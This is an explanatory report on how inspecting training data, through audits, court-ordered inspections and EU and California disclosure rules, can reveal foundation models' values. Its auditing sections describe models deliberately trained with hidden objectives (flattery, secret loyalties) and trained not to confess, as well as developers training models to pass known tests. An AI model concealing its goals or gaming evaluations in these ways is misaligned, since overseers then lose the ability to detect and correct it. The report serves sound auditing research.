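# Inspecting training data to understand the values of foundation models

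## Training data, values and how one might reveal the other

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and adapts to many uses. The most familiar are the language models behind chatbots. Their developers gather trillions of words, mostly from the web, and train a model to continue that text, then train it on much smaller sets of examples so that it behaves as an assistant. People ask these assistants questions with no single correct answer, such as whether to leave a job or how to deal with a difficult parent, and the answers tend to reflect some views more than others. Researchers and auditors look for the source of these tendencies in the training data, and sometimes try to predict them before training begins.

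Inspecting training data can mean counting words in a corpus (the body of text a model trains on), reading fine-tuning examples one by one, or removing a suspect batch and retraining the model. All of these methods have to link text to a model's values, which are regularities in how it behaves.

### Early calls to document datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset carry a datasheet on its motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses. The paper drew a comparison with the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, a practice machine learning lacked. The dataset's maker fills in the datasheet by answering set questions, which *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises. They cover who created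 the dataset, on whose behalf and who funded it, whether it holds every possible instance or only a sample, whether it identifies groups of people by gender or race, and whether data about individuals came from them or from third parties.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that the large collections of internet text used to train language models overrepresent hegemonic viewpoints (roughly, those of groups that already dominate). They also warned that developers who collect ever larger datasets risk "documentation debt", where nobody described the data at the time and it is now too big to describe afterwards. They wanted developers to curate and document their datasets carefully instead of taking in everything on the web.

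Datasheets still have advocates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require one for every training dataset admitted to a registry. But *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first in a series of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, says that developers often withhold pretraining data even when they publish the model, and that their documentation tends to lack the detail needed to reproduce or fully understand the work. To address this, the institute published its own corpus.

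### The stages of training

The institute went further with a later model family and released the data for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), including a "Think" version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The table follows the Think version. A token is a word or a piece of one.

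| Stage | One item of data | Data for Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A document | 5.93 trillion tokens: 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% code, the rest mostly mathematics |
| Midtraining | A document, worked problem or sample dialogue | About 100 billion tokens, much of it machine-written mathematics, code and question-answering |
| Long-context extension | A long document | 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B), two-thirds of it midtraining text again |
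| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | A prompt and the response wanted | About 2.27 million examples (7B) |
| Preference training | A prompt with a better and a worse response | Completions from another model, Qwen3 32B, against worse ones |
| Reinforcement learning | A prompt and a way of scoring responses | Mathematics, code, instruction-following and chat prompts |

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the actual next token in a text. Nobody labels documents as examples of good or bad conduct, but developers do select them heavily. Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, adult sites, repetitive pages and non-English text removed 84.6 percent of them, and deduplication cut the remainder to 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each page for quality, using mainly chatbot exchanges and collections of plain-language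 explanations as its examples of good text. The best pages could enter the mix up to seven times. To set the proportions of topics, the team trained many tiny models and looked for the mixture that did best on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, which sharply increased the share of science and software. These choices aren't explicitly about values, but together they determine whose writing the model sees and how often.

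The final pretraining mix holds 3.87 billion documents. Spending one second on each would take about 123 years, which gives some idea of what Bender and colleagues meant by "documentation debt".

Midtraining uses less than 2 percent as much text as pretraining, but the text is chosen much more deliberately. About 6 percent of it is instruction data and another 8 percent is reasoning traces. Ettinger and colleagues included both to prepare the model for the later stages. The model is therefore trained on assistant-style dialogue before the fine-tuning that is supposed to make it an assistant, and someone who reads only the fine-tuning sets will miss that earlier dialogue.

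The last three stages make up post-training. In SFT the model learns to reproduce the response in each example. Mathematics, science and code account for about 72 percent of the Olmo 3 examples. Three safety sets supply roughly 90,000 more, or 4 percent, and 290 examples concern the model's own identity. Another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the responses to the chat and safety prompts. The team also made a clear decision about values, described in half a line in a list of clean-up rules, when it filtered out examples whose reasoning excessively reflected Chinese political values.

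Preference training shows the model pairs of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method used here, trains the model directly on these pairs to favour the preferred response. Earlier work treated this stage mainly as a way to bring a model closer to human values. Ettinger and colleagues used it to improve reasoning, and built pairs in which one response was clearly more capable than the other. "Preference data" therefore does not necessarily record any person's preferences.

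Reinforcement learning gives an inspector the least to read. The model writes its own responses, a checking program or another judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The inspector can read the prompts and the scoring rule, but the dataset contains no text showing the desired behavior. The effect on behavior can still be large. When the team extended this stage from 750 to 2,300 steps on the same dataset, the 32B model's score on safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

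### What counts as a model's value

A safety score is a crude summary of conduct, and "value" needs a more precise meaning. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a value as any normative consideration (one about what is good or what someone ought to do) that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. In the paper's example, a student asks for career advice. The model has to weigh financial security against personal fulfilment and family expectations, and whichever of these prevails counts as a value. The paper identifies values from responses alone and makes no claim about the model's internals.

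To see which values appear in practice, researchers took a week of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and kept the 308,210 that called more for interpretation than for facts. They used a language model to label the values Claude expressed in each and found 3,307 distinct ones. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). Many others depended on the context. For instance, "healthy boundaries" was typical of relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" was typical of discussions of disputed events. A model's values in this sense are closer to a pattern across situations than to a fixed set of principles.

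A model can express a value without stating it, that is, without naming or defending it. If someone complains that their job no longer matches its description, advice to reshape the role expresses a regard for personal agency, even if neither word appears. Huang and colleagues found that the values Claude stated were mostly ethical and epistemic, such as harm prevention and intellectual honesty, and that Claude stated them more often when it resisted or redirected the user. Strong resistance occurred in only 3.0 percent of conversations. Asking a model for its principles in a questionnaire may therefore give a poor picture of the considerations behind its ordinary advice.

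Capabilities are also distinct from values. A model that can argue well for either quitting a job or staying has both capabilities, and its values show in which case it makes when the person asking has left the matter open. The distinction is not always clear. More than half of the values in the Claude data were practical or epistemic ones, like thoroughness and clarity, and a model too weak to be thorough will hardly express thoroughness.

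The measurements may also be biased, because Claude models labelled Claude's own conversations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a model whose training stressed helpfulness may be quick to see it. Human reviewers judged the extracted values accurate 98.8 percent of the time, but any attempt to link training data to these values still relies on estimates of them.

### From text to character

Text could produce a leaning of this kind because pretraining data is full of people giving advice, and a model that predicts such text well must learn how different sorts of people advise. Post-training then strengthens some of those patterns at the expense of others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this rough idea into a hypothesis in *The Persona Selection Model*. They give the example of a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a job reference, unaware that he wants the job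 himself. A model needs some representation of what he wants to continue the story plausibly. They call the characters that a model learns to simulate personas, and they think post-training mostly refines one of them, "the Assistant".

A forum copy of their essay, *the persona selection model*, puts the hypothesis in terms of probability. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over characters that the Assistant might be. Each training example, a prompt *x* with a response *y*, then serves as evidence. Characters who would answer *x* with *y* gain weight and the rest lose it, as in Bayes' rule:

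P(character | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, character) × P(character)

Suppose that after pretraining, the Assistant is a cautious adviser with probability 0.8 and a bold one with probability 0.2. A training example then has it tell someone to turn down a secure job, which the bold adviser would do 60 percent of the time and the cautious one 10 percent. The probability of the bold adviser rises to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08), or 0.6. One example would shift a real model far less, but in the same direction. The bold adviser also has habits concerning investments and medical treatment that appear nowhere in the example, and those become more likely too. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain why training on insecure code can make a model hostile in general, one of several cases of surprising generalisation.

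Some of their evidence is behavioural. When they began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued with the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a stock motif in stories about AI takeover, and it is hard to see what in post-training would have rewarded it. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to assistant-like character and was already present before post-training. Controlled pretraining experiments also suggest that some of a model's character comes from pretraining.

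Some cases fit the hypothesis poorly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, answered that it was not, and then reversed itself, which people don't generally do. Marks and colleagues reply that the model was trying and failing to portray a coherent character. That may be right, but this kind of reply can explain almost any strange behaviour, which makes the hypothesis harder to test than it first appears. They acknowledge that structures inherited from pretraining may be easier for researchers to find than new ones, and they say they are unsure how complete the account is. The same uncertainty affects a forum essay that applies the hypothesis to three alignment techniques, *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, because its verdict on each technique depends on how much of a model's behaviour the persona explains.

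The hypothesis is a reason to consider what sort of person would have written a training example, as well as what the example presents as good. If much of a model's behaviour has sources outside any persona, considering the writer will not reveal them.

### Containing, teaching and causing

People can inspect training data to learn what it contains, what a model will learn from it, or which part of it caused something the model already does. These questions are easy to confuse, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A developer fine-tunes an assistant on 10,000 answers to personal questions. Of these, 600 concern a choice between a secure job and a risky one, and 450 of those recommend the secure job.

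The figure of 450 out of 600, or 75 percent, describes what the data contains. Calculating it requires the data and a rule for what counts as a recommendation. The rule needs care, because two readers could easily disagree about whether an answer counts if it praises both jobs and ends with a reminder about the rent.

What the assistant will learn depends on the model as well as the data. If the assistant recommended the secure job half the time before fine-tuning, these examples should push it towards security. If it did so 90 percent of the time, the same examples could push it towards risk. The assistant may also learn something unrelated to jobs. It might become more deferential to families if the 450 answers often mention what the asker's parents would think, or more inclined to give firm recommendations of any kind. The length of training matters too, as the extra reinforcement learning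 on Olmo 3 showed. A good way to study this question is to write down a forecast first, then measure the assistant before and after fine-tuning.

Suppose the trained assistant tells a nurse not to open a bakery. The 450 answers are the most obvious explanation because they resemble this advice, but the fine-tuning set might also include 40 answers about pensions that dwell on financial ruin, and the pretraining corpus surely has forum threads about failed restaurants. Resemblance alone cannot show which data caused the advice. To test the 450 answers, the developer can remove them, retrain from the same starting point and ask the nurse's question several times, since responses vary. If the advice changes, those answers mattered. If it does not, they were not necessary, though they might have been enough had the pension answers been absent. The developer could therefore predict the shift towards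 security correctly from the 75 percent figure and still be wrong about which data caused it.

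## Why auditors ask for training data and how they get to see it

The developer in the example above can count the 450 answers, remove them and retrain the assistant because the developer owns everything involved. Outside auditors usually own none of it, and companies commonly let them question a model and read a summary of how it was built, but not see the training data. How much this weakens an audit depends on how much an auditor can learn from questions alone.

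### What questions alone can miss

An auditor who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs has black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is too little. Nobody can try every possible input, so black-box tests can prove that a model has a problem but not that it has none. Auditors also have to guess which inputs are relevant, and their guesses shape the results. For example, an auditor who suspects that a model favours secure jobs will ask it about jobs, and those questions won't reveal whether it also steers people towards expensive medical treatment.

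A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Asking the model to explain its decisions doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give often don't match how they reached those decisions.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a developer built and deployed a system, including code, documentation, internal test results and training data. They think such information helps auditors design tests, gives them clues about possible problems and lets them trace problems to a source. For instance, if an unrepresentative group of people wrote a developer's training examples, an auditor has a reason to test for that group's social biases. Auditors can also read the data before deciding what to ask. In the job example, an auditor who suspected the model of caution about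 careers might not think to ask it about pensions, but would after coming across the 40 pension answers about financial ruin.

Researchers have made such discoveries in public datasets. Casper and colleagues cite work by Birhane and colleagues and by Thiel, who found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users of widely used training sets had overlooked. They didn't need to know which prompt would make a model produce that material, but they would have needed the models to learn what effect it had.

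*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) presents an opposing view. It defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because outputs are evidence about the actual system, whatever its inner workings, and because this access carries fewer risks than stronger forms. An auditor who had the complete corpus but not the model could not tell whether a leaning in the text had survived post-training. Casper and colleagues also consider queries useful, but they disagree with developers who want to limit audits to them.

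### Searching for a hidden objective

The most direct evidence comes from an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a secret objective and other groups try to find it. Since the organisers know the objective, they can score the auditors. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such a game. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026), a team with the model's weights (its parameters) and its training data uncovered the objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

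This supports the case for deeper access, but it supports access to training data less clearly. The successful team had both the weights and the data, so comparing the teams cannot show how much the weights or the data contributed. Goyal and colleagues measured how audits improve with more access, data and computing power, and found that deeper access can bring diminishing returns. But by "data" they mean the number of queries an auditor may make, so their study does not show how much access to training data helps either.

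Later work suggests that skilled questioning can reveal a good deal. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. A language-model agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

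The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with its best tool. In that tool, a second model writes many varied openings, and the target model continues them as raw text, outside the chat format in which it normally acts as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the target's activations did worse, and one of them lowered success to 22.3 percent. None of the 13 configurations let the agent search training data, so it is unclear how much a search would have added. Sheshadri and colleagues released the training data along with the models, so someone could now run the comparison.

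The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so an auditor's success rate in such a game partly reflects the game's design. The researchers trained some models on documents that describe the behaviour, a method inspired by the earlier auditing game, and others on conversations that demonstrate it. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on the first group. It helped much less on the second, and its advantage largely disappeared when those models had also received the stronger training not to confess.

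Tests that use planted behaviours probably make searching training data look easier than it normally is. The conversational training sets in *AuditBench* contain 6,000 transcripts, half of which demonstrate the behaviour. An auditor who read ten at random would have about a one in a thousand chance of seeing no demonstrations. If someone mixed the same 3,000 demonstrations into the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples of Olmo 3, the auditor would have to read about 2,300 examples for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it.

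An ordinary leaning is even harder to investigate. Nobody has written down the right answer, and the leaning may come from a slight imbalance across millions of unremarkable documents rather than from a batch of examples meant to produce it. The game is good evidence that deeper access helps auditors find something a person deliberately put into a model, which is a realistic worry because outsiders can plant text on the web for developers to collect. The game is much weaker evidence that the same access would reveal why an assistant prefers secure jobs.

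### From a description to full release

Access to training data comes in degrees. The degree largely determines whether an auditor can answer questions about contents, learning or causes.

At a minimum, a developer can describe its training data to auditors. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes several levels of detail. At the minimal level, evaluators learn which topics and websites the developer excluded and which subjects the fine-tuning covers. At the next level, they also learn proportions, such as the share of "dual-use" material (information with both harmless and dangerous applications) and an estimate of how much of it got past the filters. Comprehensive disclosure adds the full composition of the dataset, the rules for filtering and deduplication, the contractors who supplied human data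 and the methods for generating synthetic data. The paper focuses on dangerous capabilities, so an audit of values would need other categories, but it could easily use the same levels.

A description of the training data can answer simple questions about its contents if the description is accurate and uses the right categories. Unlike the data, it can also record what the developer removed. For example, nobody could reliably infer the Olmo 3 team's rule about Chinese political values from the examples that remain. A description may give an auditor ideas about what the model will learn, but not enough for a firm forecast, and it cannot identify the cause of a particular answer. Disclosure laws require some developers to publish such descriptions.

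The weakness is that the developer writes the description. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a partial remedy, a time-stamped log that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. For pretraining data, it would record each source and its licence, the filtering policies, the resulting dataset versions, and who approved any exceptions. An auditor could check whether a description written in June matches the dataset that entered training in March, but still could not tell from the log whether the developer had recorded everything.

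A developer can go further and answer queries about the data without letting the auditor read it freely. Charnock and colleagues place "controlled querying" at their comprehensive level. The auditor might ask how many fine-tuning examples mention a pension, or ask for a random 50 of them. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025) suggests that governments could give qualified auditors the right to run attribution queries, which search for the training text that contributed to a given model output. Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which the auditor develops a program on mock versions of the model and data, and the developer then runs it on the real ones.

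These queries work well when the auditor has a precise question about what the data contains. They work less well for vague suspicions, because people notice things they weren't looking for by reading around a result. An attribution query can list training data that may have caused a behaviour, but testing whether it did, or forecasting what the model will learn, requires a way to train on the data or a sample of it.

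The next option is supervised access, in which auditors work with the data itself on the developer's premises or equipment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends secure environments for sensitive material, with monitored devices or on-site work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes "clean rooms" for technical evaluators, with no outside network and no export of data. There, an auditor can read examples, run classifiers and follow up anything odd. If the room also has the model and enough computing power, the auditor can test forecasts and suspected causes too. Without a budget for training runs, the auditor can only inspect the data and not run these tests, but few descriptions of secure rooms mention one.

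Time is another limit. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Neither period was chosen to allow for a search through trillions of words.

Working on a company's premises does not guarantee much access either. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the investigators were limited to seven questions agreed beforehand, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company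 to hosting third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. Hosted evaluators do not automatically get to see the training data, and Goyal and colleagues discuss such "embedded evaluators" mainly as a way to get access to models.

With full release, anyone can download the data. In principle, this serves all the purposes above and lets outsiders check one another's work instead of relying on a single auditor. But answering questions about causes also takes the training code, the model from before the training stage being studied, and a lot of computing power. A university group might repeat a fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3 but is unlikely to repeat the pretraining. Unlike access through a secure room, release also cannot be undone. If a developer discovers private medical records in the corpus, it cannot recall copies from the internet.

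### Inspection by court order

Copyright cases against OpenAI provide a documented example of supervised access. The plaintiffs want to know whether the training data contains their books and articles. Their question isn't about values, but their experience gives a good idea of what working in a controlled environment is like.

In September 2024, a group of authors suing OpenAI in California, including Sarah Silverman and Paul Tremblay, agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training data. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party view that data. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) lists the conditions. The data would be on a secured computer without internet or network access at OpenAI's San Francisco office. Visitors would have to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes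 but could not copy any training data into them. A federal magistrate judge then adopted the protocol, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

Later in the same case, the court ordered OpenAI to produce a complete English-language training dataset instead of part of it (Debevoise, *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up*, 2025). The court also let OpenAI keep the dataset's size and technical specifications sealed, and told the parties to file an updated security protocol.

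Things went less smoothly in New York, where several news organisations are suing OpenAI. Much of the public account comes from a motion for sanctions by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes The New York Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis, and the motion presents one side's allegations. At a hearing in September 2024, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching its training datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops on which the plaintiffs could search the data themselves, and the court agreed.

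The plaintiffs report nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They claim that OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had sent in advance and shut down running searches. By November the legal teams had spent over 150 hours on the search, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). OpenAI engineers then erased the plaintiffs' programs and search results from one of the dedicated machines. The two sides spent another three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself, in effect moving from supervised access back to answers to queries.

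The News Plaintiffs' central accusation, which concerns the original claim about search tools, is that OpenAI had already built tools to search its training data for their articles. They say a company witness admitted this in April 2026, six weeks after the main period for gathering evidence had ended. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the public version of the testimony is largely redacted, as The New York Times (2026) notes in a report on its own case. OpenAI rejects the whole account. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes the company as saying it put "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" into the process. In the filing covered by Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI describes the disputed conduct as routine and says the plaintiffs mischaracterise what happened.

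The plaintiffs spent months seeking a collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations and won an order requiring OpenAI to produce it. In May 2026 OpenAI told them that the collection had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. The plaintiffs call this obfuscation. Whatever the explanation, they had access to the files for a year without knowing it, which is a fairly strong argument for giving inspectors a usable description along with the data.

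An auditor of values would find the same room harder to use. The newspapers can search for exact matches to text they own, but an auditor looking for "advice that treats risk as irresponsible" would need to read samples, write a labelling rule, run a classifier and revise it repeatedly. Restrictions on software and notes would interfere with every step. Reading alone would not be enough, because an auditor who spent one second on each document would cover only about 0.014 percent of the Olmo 3 pretraining corpus in 150 hours.

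### Why developers withhold data

Goyal and colleagues identify trade secrets and privacy as companies' main grounds for resisting deeper access. The trade secrets argument has merit, because much of the skill in building a model goes into choosing its data, and the results are easy to copy. A competitor who saw the final percentages of the Olmo 3 mixture, for instance, could skip the experiments that produced them. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally pass on what they have learned.

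Casper and colleagues reply that other industries already manage comparable risks. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under professional rules and contracts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. AI companies also recruit one another's researchers, who may take with them more useful knowledge than an auditor would. The *Modified Stipulated Protective Order in Books cases* (2025) lets a party restrict extremely sensitive material to the other side's lawyers. Similar limits would let an auditor study a company's data without competitors learning its training recipe.

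Personal data raises a separate problem, because the people at risk have no part in the arrangement. A web corpus contains names, addresses and confessions that their authors never expected an auditor to read, and chat logs can be even more intimate. A developer that opens such material to more readers may be failing the people in it, even if those readers behave well. Removing personal details first can protect them, but it can also ruin the data. When OpenAI handed over 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the New York case, it made over 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation, and the News Plaintiffs quote the judge as calling the result "unusable". This is a particular problem when auditing values, since whether advice to leave a job is reckless often depends on the asker's savings, health and family. Supervised reading of lightly redacted samples seems better than either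 full release or heavy redaction.

Some data is dangerous in itself. A corpus may include material useful for building weapons, and a safety dataset may hold prompts that reliably defeat a model's safeguards. This is a strong reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to exclude vetted auditors, and the child-abuse material in public datasets shows the harm that can result when nobody outside looks. Developers could also withhold only the hazardous portion, though an auditor would then want some evidence that it was really hazardous.

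Secure rooms do least to address developers' fear of legal exposure, because a developer has reason to fear an accurate finding as much as a leak. The Free Speech Center reports that Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated works, so a company's lawyers can reasonably advise against inviting anyone to list what is in a corpus. A confidentiality agreement may not help if a court later orders the auditor to testify. There is a persuasive case that a company should not escape liability by hiding the evidence, and courts can order inspection anyway, but neither gives a developer a reason to volunteer. Developers might cooperate more readily if an audit covered only values and did not report who owns the text.

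Legal risk can also affect whether training data is kept for auditors to inspect. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows these lawsuits, reproduces a letter in which OpenAI's lawyer said the company had deleted two book datasets around mid-2022, after using them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The lawyer said they were deleted because they were no longer in use, and had not yet located copies for the authors suing the company to inspect. Even if legal risk played no part in that deletion, a company that sees old training data mainly as a liability has little incentive to keep it.

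## What disclosure laws make public

The European Union and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data, but neither requires them to say anything about a model's values. The European rule mainly serves people with legal rights to enforce, such as copyright holders, and California defends its law as a way to inform consumers. Most people will never get to inspect training data in a developer's secure room, and for many commercial models these descriptions are the only official account of the data that they can read.

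### The European template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) on the European market, including open-source developers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The summary must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and alignment.

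The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Part of the form | What the provider must enter |
|---|---|
| General information | Names of the provider, the model and any model it modifies; types of content; languages; date of the latest data; size of each medium in one of three bands (for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more) |
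| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset; a general description of the others |
| Private datasets | For data licensed from rightsholders, only whether there is any and in which medium; for other private data, names if they are publicly known and otherwise a general description |
| Scraped web data | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; collection dates; kinds of website; the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content (for small companies, the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower) |
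| User data | Whether the provider trained on people's interactions with its models or its other products, and which products |
| Synthetic data | Whether the provider trained on the output of AI models; names of those on the market and information about any others |
| Other sources | A description of anything else, such as examples that hired people wrote or labelled |
| Data processing | Measures to respect copyright opt-outs and to remove illegal content |

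Some of these fields would help someone inspecting a model's values. A list of domains can give readers a rough idea of whose writing the model saw, such as whether the data included many religious sites or hardly any newspapers from outside the United States. The synthetic data field can show which other models' answers it learned to copy. For example, the Olmo 3 team would probably have to name DeepSeek R1, which wrote the responses to Olmo 3's chat and safety prompts.

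The biggest gap is how much data came from each source. The Commission chose not to require the exact mix, in order to protect trade secrets. The domain list doesn't include amounts, so a reader can't tell whether a forum supplied a thousand pages or a hundred million. The list also covers only what the provider scraped or had scraped for it, so a provider that takes web text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, just names the archive.

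The size bands are too wide to be very useful. Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens fall into the same band as a corpus of 2 billion tokens. Maynard compared 11 published summaries and found that Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with 3 billion parameters were all listed in the top band.

The definition of a "large" dataset could let a developer describe only in general terms the data it chose most deliberately to shape the assistant. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 percent of all the public data used in the same medium. If everything in Olmo 3's training came from public datasets, the threshold would be about 180 billion tokens. The whole midtraining mix is only about 100 billion tokens, and the fine-tuning sets are far smaller, so none of them would count as large.

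The form also requires little detail about how providers select data. A provider that uses only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to choosing that part. But the section on removing illegal content expressly excludes other "data selection practices", so the form probably would not have required disclosure of Olmo 3's rule for filtering out reasoning that reflected Chinese political values.

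Suppose the developer in the earlier example hired people to write its 10,000 answers to personal questions. It might enter "advice on everyday topics, written by contractors" under "other sources". That description would be true and might well satisfy the AI Office, but nobody could learn from it that 75 percent of the relevant answers recommend the secure job.

### California's twelve items

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of a generative AI system that is publicly available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its own website. A court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) sets out the twelve topics, which in shortened form are:

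1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which may be a general range.
4. The types of data points.
5. Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
7. Whether they include personal information.
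8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information (data about groups of consumers, without identities).
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose.
10. When the developer collected the data, and whether collection continues.
11. When the developer first used the datasets.
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law has no equivalent of the European domain list, but items 2 and 9 concern purposes, which the European form mostly doesn't cover. Read strictly, item 9 would apply to the Olmo 3 rule about Chinese political values. But the statute does not define how much detail "high-level" means, as noted in a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles.

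*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, explains that the law covers releases since January 2022 and applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning. It exempts certain security, aviation and federal defence systems, but not small companies or open models. The law sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law.

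### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic posted California disclosures early on. According to Mondaq, neither company identified a specific dataset. Both listed public information, data from partners, data from users and human evaluators, and synthetic data. Anthropic added that it gathers public web text with a general-purpose crawler and that personal information is "incidentally" present.

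An inspector could conclude very little about values from this. The two companies list almost the same categories, so the disclosures cannot explain any differences in the advice their assistants give. OpenAI also groups the data across its systems, as Popular AI notes, so its disclosure cannot explain why one OpenAI model behaves differently from another.

European compliance began slowly. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, with only a very brief description of its training data. Google did much the same with Gemini 3 that November. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document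 for Microsoft's Phi-4.

They scored these five documents on 242 questions, such as whether the provider gave contact details. Each answer earned 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance. They used the scores to calculate one grade for transparency (clear, complete, consistent and correct information) and another for usefulness (whether readers can find and understand it). *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026), by the same authors, reports that only the Phi-4 document failed and that the leading developers had still published nothing to assess.

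The summary for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, received the best grades, an A and an A+. The developers filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. The assessors gave full marks to their account of public datasets and treated the usefulness questions about scraped, private and user data as inapplicable, which suggests that the models rely mainly on public datasets. Where a summary links to those datasets, a reader can download them and measure which viewpoints are common. This wouldn't establish what Apertus values, because the form doesn't require developers to state the proportions of the data, and filtering may have changed the balance of views. But it would be a reasonable basis for a guess that someone could test on the model.

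Microsoft's document got a D and an F. When asked whether it had used public data, the company replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document omitted the questions about user data, so readers can't rule out that Phi-4 picked up its manner from conversations with customers.

These grades measure how well a developer completed the form, so a developer can get a good grade without disclosing much. Bria AI got an A for usefulness and a B+ for transparency, but its model uses only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about that.

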